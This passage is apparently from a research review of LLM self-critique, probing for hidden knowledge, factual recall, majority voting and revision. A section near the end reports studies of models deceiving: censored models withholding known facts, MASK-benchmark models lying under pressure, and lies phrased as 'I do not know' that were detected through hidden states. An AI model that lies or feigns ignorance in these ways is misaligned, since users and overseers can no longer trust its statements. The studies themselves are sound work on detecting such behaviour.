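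Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did little for these facts. Its accuracy at stating them stayed at 45 percent across the three datasets, and its verification score rose from 73 to 75 percent. It accepted more true values (82 to 90 percent) but rejected slightly fewer altered ones (64 to 61 percent). Both settings involve some thinking, so the result does not contradict Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers some facts that models miss when asked directly.

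The researchers also found traces of the multi-verse state in frontier models, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

### Aesthetic gaps

Many people can recognise a good story that they could not have written. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same difference in models to the search that writing requires. A writer has to find one good text among a vast number of possible ones, whereas a judge only has to reduce a finished text to a verdict. In the paper's experiments, two Qwen3 models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, acting as referee, preferred the winners to single drafts more than half the time, even when there were only two stories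 to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

Stories have no answer key, so the result depends on the judge's taste, and language models share tastes that people do not. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. Each model picked GPT-4's description over the human one 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people picked it 36 percent of the time.

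Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model on its own comparisons, adding new criteria as training went on. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. Aesthetic self-critique can move a model's writing towards the model's own preferences, which benefits readers to the extent that they share them.

### When the judge is no better than the writer

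Some studies find no gap between recognising and producing answers. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models answer a question several times, then compared the answer each model chose as its best with one picked at random. The tests covered maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, with models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. Sometimes it was much worse. On trivia, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 37.1 percent with random picks and 20.2 percent with its own choices.

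This conflicts less with Song's results than it seems. Song's gaps on maths were often only a few points, and a test of 1,319 maths questions can easily miss an effect of that size. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, gained 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested also gained a little on nearly every task.

In follow-up tests, the judge could reject absurd answers, but the model's own errors were plausible enough to mislead it. When wrong trivia answers were replaced with answers to unrelated questions, choosing was much more accurate than generating. Making wrong maths answers 100 times too large or too small also helped. Two FLAN models, which learned by filling in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, were clearly better at choosing than generating, by 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthfulness. Their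 training data also differed from that of the other models, so the cause remains uncertain.

Models may also favour their own text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models gave their own answers higher win rates than reference judgements did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with human labels, found that judges preferred their own model or family in most pairings. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. In the product, paper and film descriptions that Żatuchin reanalysed, models favoured their own text over other models' by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

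A model's general bias toward its own text matters less in a closed loop than when it compares its answers with those of other models. Every candidate in the loop is the model's own, so the bias raises all the scores together and leaves their order unchanged. But the bias does make the model less likely to reject a bad answer and try again.

Shared mistakes do more damage, because they raise the scores of particular wrong answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) examined judges that preferred their own wrong answers to correct ones from other models. Rewording the answers to disguise their authorship reduced the bias but did not remove it, since a judge still recognised an opinion it shared. Rewording can be done inside a closed loop, but it does not correct the mistaken belief.

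## How much do models know that they do not state?

The possible gain from self-critique depends partly on how much knowledge a model's first answer leaves unused. Overlapping teams at Google Research and the Technion, a university in Israel, have tried to measure this, first by reading the internal states of small models and later by questioning larger models in several ways.

### Ranking answers from inside a model

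Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question they collect plausible answers and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If K is 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the model knows the fact fully. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use the computations behind them. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

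The internal score in this study comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the network computes as it processes a question and a candidate answer. If h is that list, the probe's score is

score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from w and adds the results to a constant b. The function σ then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. On the Volvo question, the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B were:

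| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

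The probe ranked both right answers above the wrong ones, but it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. K measures only the order of the answers.

The full study tested Gemma and two other open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions were about who makes a product, who wrote a work, whom a person is married to or which record label represents a musician. Such questions have many possible answers, so guessing rarely works. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question. For 64 percent of questions the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it.

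The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, equivalent to a K of 0.70 against one of 0.50, and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The best external score was always the model's own verdict on the answer, ahead of its probability of writing that answer. Asking a model to judge answers therefore brings out some of what its first answers miss. Llama's gap was small because its verdicts were fairly good.

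On 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it. This fell to 7.2 percent under a stricter test, which required that no version of the right answer appeared in the samples and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. An answer with a probability of 0.3 percent would have about a 95 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that, and too rare for best-of-N to find.

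### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

The probe learned from answers that the researchers had marked, so some of the knowledge it showed might have come from their marking. It is unlikely to have learned the facts themselves, because its 2,000 training questions did not overlap with the test questions, and the researchers also removed questions about marriages that would have revealed a test answer in reverse. Halving the training set made little difference, which suggests that the probe learned a general sign of correctness.

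The choice of training examples also mattered, because a model mostly gives right answers to questions it knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't. A probe trained on such a mixture might learn to detect whether the model knows the topic, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave at a high temperature. Since the correct examples were always answers that the model readily wrote, the probe could have learned simply to favour probable answers, but it would then have ranked the answers the model never wrote near the bottom.

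The probe did add the weights w. Gemma's hidden state already contained the information about the B58, but the researchers' labels showed the probe how to read it. An unaided model has no such labels, so the 40 percent gap shows what a trained probe can extract from a model, not what self-critique would gain.

It is also unclear what probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. When a strong association leads a model to a wrong answer, its internal processing can look nearly identical to when it answers correctly. "BMW" for the B58 looks like an error of this kind, yet the probe ranked it second from last. This is only one example, though, and a probe that catches some errors may miss others.

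Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, doubt that one needs to look inside the model. They asked models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a given set of premises, and half of them did. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A probe on its hidden states ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96 percent of the time.

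The model's output probabilities already contained most of the information about which conclusions were valid. The model favoured "yes" more strongly when a conclusion was valid, and ranking conclusions by how strongly it favoured "yes" was right 89 percent of the time. A bias towards one answer can lower accuracy without changing this ranking. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the cut-off so that half of the answers were "yes" worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

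In this test, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was 7.6 points for the smallest model and 0.8 points for one with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already present in the output and is missed because the threshold is badly placed. This does not explain the 40 percent gap, because K depends only on rankings within a question, and moving a threshold does not change them. The tasks also differ, since the logic problems supplied all the necessary premises while the factual questions required recall. Neither study tested models with more than 9 billion parameters, so they do not show how much hidden knowledge, in this sense, the leading models have.

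### Encoded facts that models cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues used only models' written output, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They tested 13 models on ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model attempted each task eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

Two of the tasks checked whether the model had encoded the fact. One was the passage completion described earlier, and the other showed the same passage with a question in place of its last sentence. A model counted as having encoded the fact if it passed either one without thinking. Another four tasks were open questions with no passage. Two asked for the later-mentioned item, such as the club where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it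 passed all four. The remaining tasks were multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

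In the last profile, the model may have worked out the fact from other facts or made a good guess, or the encoding tasks may have missed it.

With thinking turned off, the leading models failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts, and with it on they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. Larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall a larger share of them. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

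The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of getting each task or question right would count as encoding 99 percent of the facts and knowing 66 percent. But chance alone would not produce the pattern of recall failures. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones.

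Reverse questions gave a similar result. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74 percent when it reversed that order, a drop that earlier researchers called the reversal curse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The models had stored the link between the Boardwalk and Oasis and could recognise it in either direction, contrary to some earlier researchers' conclusion that models learn a fact in one direction only. Similarly, the models in the invented-facts experiments could judge a fact before they could produce it.

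Completing a passage shows that a model can produce a fact, but not how the model learned it. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises behavioural and probing studies for rarely checking what a model saw in training. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it, and they filtered out facts that would be easy to guess from the passage. Facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so the leading models' encoding rate of 95 to 98 percent would not extend to facts such as the birthday of someone who has no page there.

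The wording of a question can matter as well. Calderon and colleagues found no overall difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones, but individual questions may still be sensitive to wording. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They separated errors that went away in at least one variant from errors that persisted in all of them. They call the first kind a semantic illusion, after a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

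The paraphrases added almost no information about the answer, so a correction suggests that the model already had the fact, unless it was a lucky guess. For a typical semantic illusion, though, a Gemma model answered only 17 percent of the paraphrases correctly, or about five out of 30, and a Llama model answered 13 percent correctly, or about four. A model could paraphrase its own question without outside help, but it would then have to work out which few of its answers to trust.

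### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly retrieves stored facts. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

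Intermediate steps have an obvious use in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, but a question about the name of a band's first venue has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how thinking affects answers to factual questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with thinking on or off. The study used two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

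One study compared pass@k with thinking and with direct answering, for k up to 100. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the two curves would converge as k grew, because direct answering would eventually produce the same answers. This happened with power sampling on MATH500. Thinking, however, stayed ahead at every k, and the gap often widened. With many attempts, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's success on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions that the benchmark labels as requiring several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

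To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think," repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the sentence once helped less, so switching on the thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. The extra tokens gave the network more rounds of computation before it answered.

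In one case, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after thinking. Its thoughts only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The repeated filler also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler matched real thinking across the pass@k curve, but it came close on a single attempt. Real thinking scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, so much of the first-attempt gain may come from computation alone.

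The rest seems to come from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while thinking and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. With thinking switched off, the same model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of the same length. When the researchers replaced the model's thoughts with this list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with full thinking, using far less text.

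When it answered directly, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Given that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, it answered correctly with thinking off. The researchers call this effect factual priming, after the way one idea brings related ones to mind in people. It may also explain why the Wikipedia passages in the encoding tasks work so well, since they surround the missing name with related facts. A thinking model can write some of that context itself.

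The facts a model writes while thinking can be false, and nothing in the self-critique loop checks them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each set of thoughts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6 percent of final answers were wrong when all the recalled facts were true, and 73.6 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 28.9 and 67.8 percent. Part of the gap exists because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared thoughts about the same question, the gap was smaller but remained. They did not insert false facts themselves, so the comparison does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

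### Why the first answer is not the limit

Thinking changes which answers a model is likely to give. If t is a possible train of thought, the probability of an answer after thinking is

P(a | q, thinking) = sum over all t of P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.001 when it answers directly. If it thinks first, one time in five its thinking brings up related facts that raise this probability to 0.5, and otherwise the probability stays the same. The overall probability after thinking is then about 0.10. A hundred direct answers would include the right one about 10 percent of the time, while a hundred answers after thinking would almost certainly include it. Sharpening the distribution of direct answers would make the right one even rarer, because other answers are much more probable.

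The claim that critique can only shift probability towards answers the model already scores highly is therefore too strong if the scores come from its first, direct answer. Writing a critique also produces extra tokens and may bring up related facts, so it could plausibly help recall in the same way. But these experiments tested thinking before an answer, not critique after one, when a wrong answer is already in the context.

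The finding also suggests another possible reason why some answers never appeared in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues' 2025 prompt told the models to return only the answer, and some of the 9 percent may be facts that the models could have reached if allowed to reason first. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that needs the right context.

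Reasoning models do not automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four models that already reason by default. The models' scores on two sets of factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 points, while maths scores fell for three of the four. Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with rewards for correct trivia answers. Its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent on new trivia questions, and from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on questions from Google searches, which it had not trained on.

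These rewards are an external signal, so the training was not a closed loop. But most of the search questions presumably asked for facts that were not in the trivia training set, so the improvement on them suggests the model had become better at retrieving what it had stored. Its reasoning did not look much better, and in many of the newly correct cases it reached the answer sooner.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

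In all of this work, models fail to state facts because they cannot retrieve them. Models can also fail to state facts they can easily retrieve, because training or the situation pushes them towards a different answer. More computation may help little in those cases.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied open models from Chinese developers, whose training leads them to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), they put 90 questions to two Qwen models and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Switching on reasoning did not significantly change how honest the models were. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model stated 26 percent of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, it stated 73 percent. Those examples had nothing to do with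 the censored topics, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

Training on ordinary conversations also helped somewhat, so part of the improvement may come from weakening the tendency to suppress knowledge rather than from teaching honesty. None of the methods tested eliminated false answers.

The same models could often recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had contained inaccuracies, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The accuracy of self-critique may therefore depend on whether an answer is presented as the model's own, even when the model has the knowledge to judge it well.

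Pressure can have a similar effect without any special training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first records what a model says about a matter, then puts it in a situation that rewards saying something else. The 30 models it tested readily contradicted themselves and often acknowledged afterwards that they had lied. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the programming model it covers and several comparable models scored around 45 percent for honesty on the same benchmark, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent.

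The text alone sometimes does not show whether a model lacks an answer or is withholding it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is not under pressure. By this definition, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know. In one set of tests on hazardous topics, Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly that reply 190 times, and 78 of the replies were lies.

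To distinguish lies from honest denials of knowledge, the researchers took 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They placed the same written denial after every question. The average difference in the model's hidden states between the two groups gave a direction that should indicate whether the model knows the answer, whatever it has said. Among identically worded denials, this direction separated lies from honest replies in two of the four models tested, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

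## How far can critique and revision raise accuracy when the model answers?

Some of what a model leaves out of its first answer appears when it answers the same question again. Best-of-N, majority voting and filtering by the model's own verdicts all exploit this by drawing several answers and returning one of them. None of these methods can return an answer that is missing from the sample. For a single question,

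accuracy = P(the sample contains a correct answer) × P(the method chooses it, if it is there)

If each answer is correct with probability p and the model draws N answers independently, the chance that the sample contains a correct one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.05 and N = 16, this is

1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56

A model that is right one time in twenty has a 56 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and a 96 percent chance in 64. With 16 attempts, a perfect judge would raise accuracy from 5 to 56 percent. A judge that picked at random would choose a correct answer in only 9 percent of the sets that contain one, which would leave accuracy at 5 percent (0.56 × 0.09).

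The average success rate doesn't show how much accuracy can improve, because the chance of a correct answer can differ greatly between questions. A model that scores 5 percent overall may have a 5 percent chance on every question, or it may always get one question in twenty right and never the others. In the second case, sampling more answers doesn't help.

### What a majority vote chooses

A majority vote returns the most frequent final answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that a large enough vote almost always returns the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right. If that answer leads every other by a margin of at least γ, and there are M possible answers, then K votes return it with probability at least

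1 − (M − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

In the algebra question used earlier to explain sharpening, the correct answer had a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.20. If the wrong texts all end in different answers, the formula guarantees that a vote over about 960 samples will be correct 95 percent of the time. That number is conservative, and a rough calculation suggests that about 130 samples would be enough.

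*Odds Law* (2026) shows that when a question has only two possible answers, the result of a majority vote depends on whether the model is right more than half the time. A vote of 101 samples is right about 98 percent of the time if each sample has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time if that chance is 40 percent. Drawing more samples therefore makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it can make the vote less likely to choose the correct answer. When there are many possible answers, a correct answer with a probability of 0.05 wins a large vote only if no wrong answer is more probable.

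Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a correct answer appears among a model's responses and how often a vote selects it. They gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct in 87.7 percent of cases. When a correct answer was present, the vote was therefore right about 89 percent of the time.

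When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43 percent of the time. A perfect judge of these samples would raise accuracy by 9.3 points. In another 12.3 percent of all cases, no sample was correct, so no method that only selects among them could succeed.

Accuracy depends more on the judge when the questions are multiple-choice. In *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), for 99.8 percent of four-option questions, at least one of seven models gave the right answer, but the most common answer was right on only 88.6 percent, less than the best single model's 95.3 percent. Seven random guesses would include the right option about 87 percent of the time, so its presence among the answers is weak evidence of what the models know.

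### Rescues and regressions

A model can also think further and then replace the winner of the vote. Ma and Zhang call such a replacement an override. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the opposite. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) ÷ (number of cases)

A method that corrects three wrong answers and spoils no right ones gains as much accuracy as one that corrects ten and spoils seven.

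In their main experiment, eight further attempts could override the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The attempts came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs it wrote, or from one of the other two models (the helper). The table shows the net change in accuracy in percentage points. The helper rows average the results for three pairs of models.

| Source of the eight attempts | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
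|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning, same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs, same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model almost never overturned the vote. When the vote was wrong and five matching attempts could override it, the new attempts usually split among several answers. They agreed on the vote's wrong answer in 31 percent of these cases and on a different answer in fewer than 5 percent. Programs overrode 20 percent of the wrong votes. Requiring six matching programs instead of five kept every correct vote from being overturned and lost few of the corrections.

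Running a program gives the model an external signal, even though the model wrote the program. To test what execution contributed, Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b predict the output of its own programs. Running the programs produced 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions produced no overrides. The evidence is slim because the 15 overrides came from only five questions. The result fits the earlier point that proof checkers contribute error-free computation.

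A more accurate helper raised accuracy the most, but mostly because it was the better model. With Qwen3-30B as its helper, R1-8B rose from 69.6 to 83.6 percent. A vote over the helper's eight answers alone scored 84.0 percent, so R1-8B's own 16 answers did not improve the result.

Self-verification did little to improve on the vote. In a separate test, the models judged each of their five leading answers four times. Switching answers only when they rejected the original all four times and accepted one alternative all four times gained 0.1 points. A different closed-loop method did better on graduate-level science questions with four options. R1-8B wrote new solutions after seeing the candidate answers, and the method overrode the vote when these solutions unanimously favoured an alternative. This produced only 13 overrides in 353 chances, but all 13 replaced a wrong answer with the right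 one.

### When wrong answers agree

Voting works best when a model's wrong answers vary and its right answers agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning changes this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same parameters, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Two Qwen3 models of different sizes answered each question from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

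The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = sum over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

C is 1 if six wrong answers are all the same and 0 if they are all different. If three are 17, two are 12 and one is 9, C is 8/30, or 0.27.

Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers the model gave across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the two modes fail on different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. C still rose in all nine combinations with enough such questions.

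Wrong answers look like knowledge when they agree. If a model tends to go wrong at the same step of its reasoning, eight samples can all contain the same mistake, and a critic that treats agreement as evidence will accept it.

Reasoning also has an opposing effect, because it reduces the number of questions on which the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. The spread can do so almost only when fewer than half of the samples are correct, which happened on 37 percent of questions without reasoning and 14 percent with it. The two effects roughly cancel. Going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

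Giving more weight to confident answers in a vote did not help. Althoubi weighted the votes by signals such as the answer's probability, the response's length and the model's own verdict, and also tried a learned combination of them. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. Weighting gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5 percent of the time.

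For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability on the answer tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi suggests that the model has already settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability reflects how firmly it has settled. The tests used only eight samples per question and did not include methods that discard low-scoring samples instead of weighting them.

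### Does revision escape the limit?

Once a model has written a critique, the critique is part of the context, so the model draws its next answer from a different distribution, much as thinking changes which facts it recalls. The limit on selection does not apply to this answer, because it need not come from the existing sample. But the critique can also make a correct answer less likely.

Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, f the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The accuracy after one revision is

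A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × f

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the model's accuracy before revision, f is the fraction of its wrong answers that it fixes, and b is the fraction of its right answers that it spoils. A model that is right 80 percent of the time must fix its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils its right ones. At 95 percent, the ratio must be above 19, so a strong model has little to gain from revision unless it very rarely spoils a right answer.

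*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) treats repeated revision as a chain of steps, each of which corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If f and b stay the same, accuracy approaches f/(f + b) whatever the starting accuracy. With f = 0.10 and b = 0.02, that is 83 percent, so a model that starts at 40 percent improves and one that starts at 95 percent gets worse. The paper also argues that a vote over many such chains can succeed even when b is larger than f, because right answers agree and wrong ones differ. Althoubi's results suggest that this assumption is weaker for reasoning models.

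### Early failures and what caused them

Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of unaided revision in 2023, putting each model through up to two rounds of the three-prompt loop described earlier. Accuracy fell in every case shown here:

| Model | Task | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
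| GPT-4 | grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | common-sense questions | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Some revisions worked. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't come, and the question is how much the bags cost at $2 each for 16 invitations. GPT-3.5 removed the missing quarter twice and answered $18. On review it corrected the mistake and answered $24. But GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

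When revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct label, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Those questions have five options, so a model that was told when its answer was wrong and guessed blindly among the remaining options, up to twice, would reach 87.9 percent. The labels therefore account for nearly all of the gain, and the critique may have contributed nothing.

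Huang and colleagues also compared critique with voting, using the same number of responses for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems over two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and scored 83.0 percent. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2 percent.

The wording of the review prompt explains some of the damage. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, used neutral prompts and set the temperature to zero, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,221 common-sense questions barely changed. It rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, a gain of one question, when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49 percent, a gain of seven questions, when the reasons came first.

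Their explanation is that a critique works like a chain of thought by giving the model more text to base its answer on. One of their results fits this closely. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 percent when it answered without reasoning and 75.92 percent after a reasoned review. It also scored 75.92 percent when it reasoned from the start, so the review only supplied the reasoning the first answer lacked.

Reasoning models now do much of their critique and revision before they answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer. The text between the two took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

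### Where revision helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much larger gains on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true and false values for the variables that make a logical formula true. For example, "A or not B", "B or C" and "not A or not C" are all true if A and B are true and C is false. Like sudokus, such problems are usually much harder to solve than to check.

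They compared this task with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The shares of answers fixed and broken in this table come from their counts:

| Model | Logic: accuracy | Wrong fixed | Right broken | Expert questions: accuracy | Wrong fixed | Right broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
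| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
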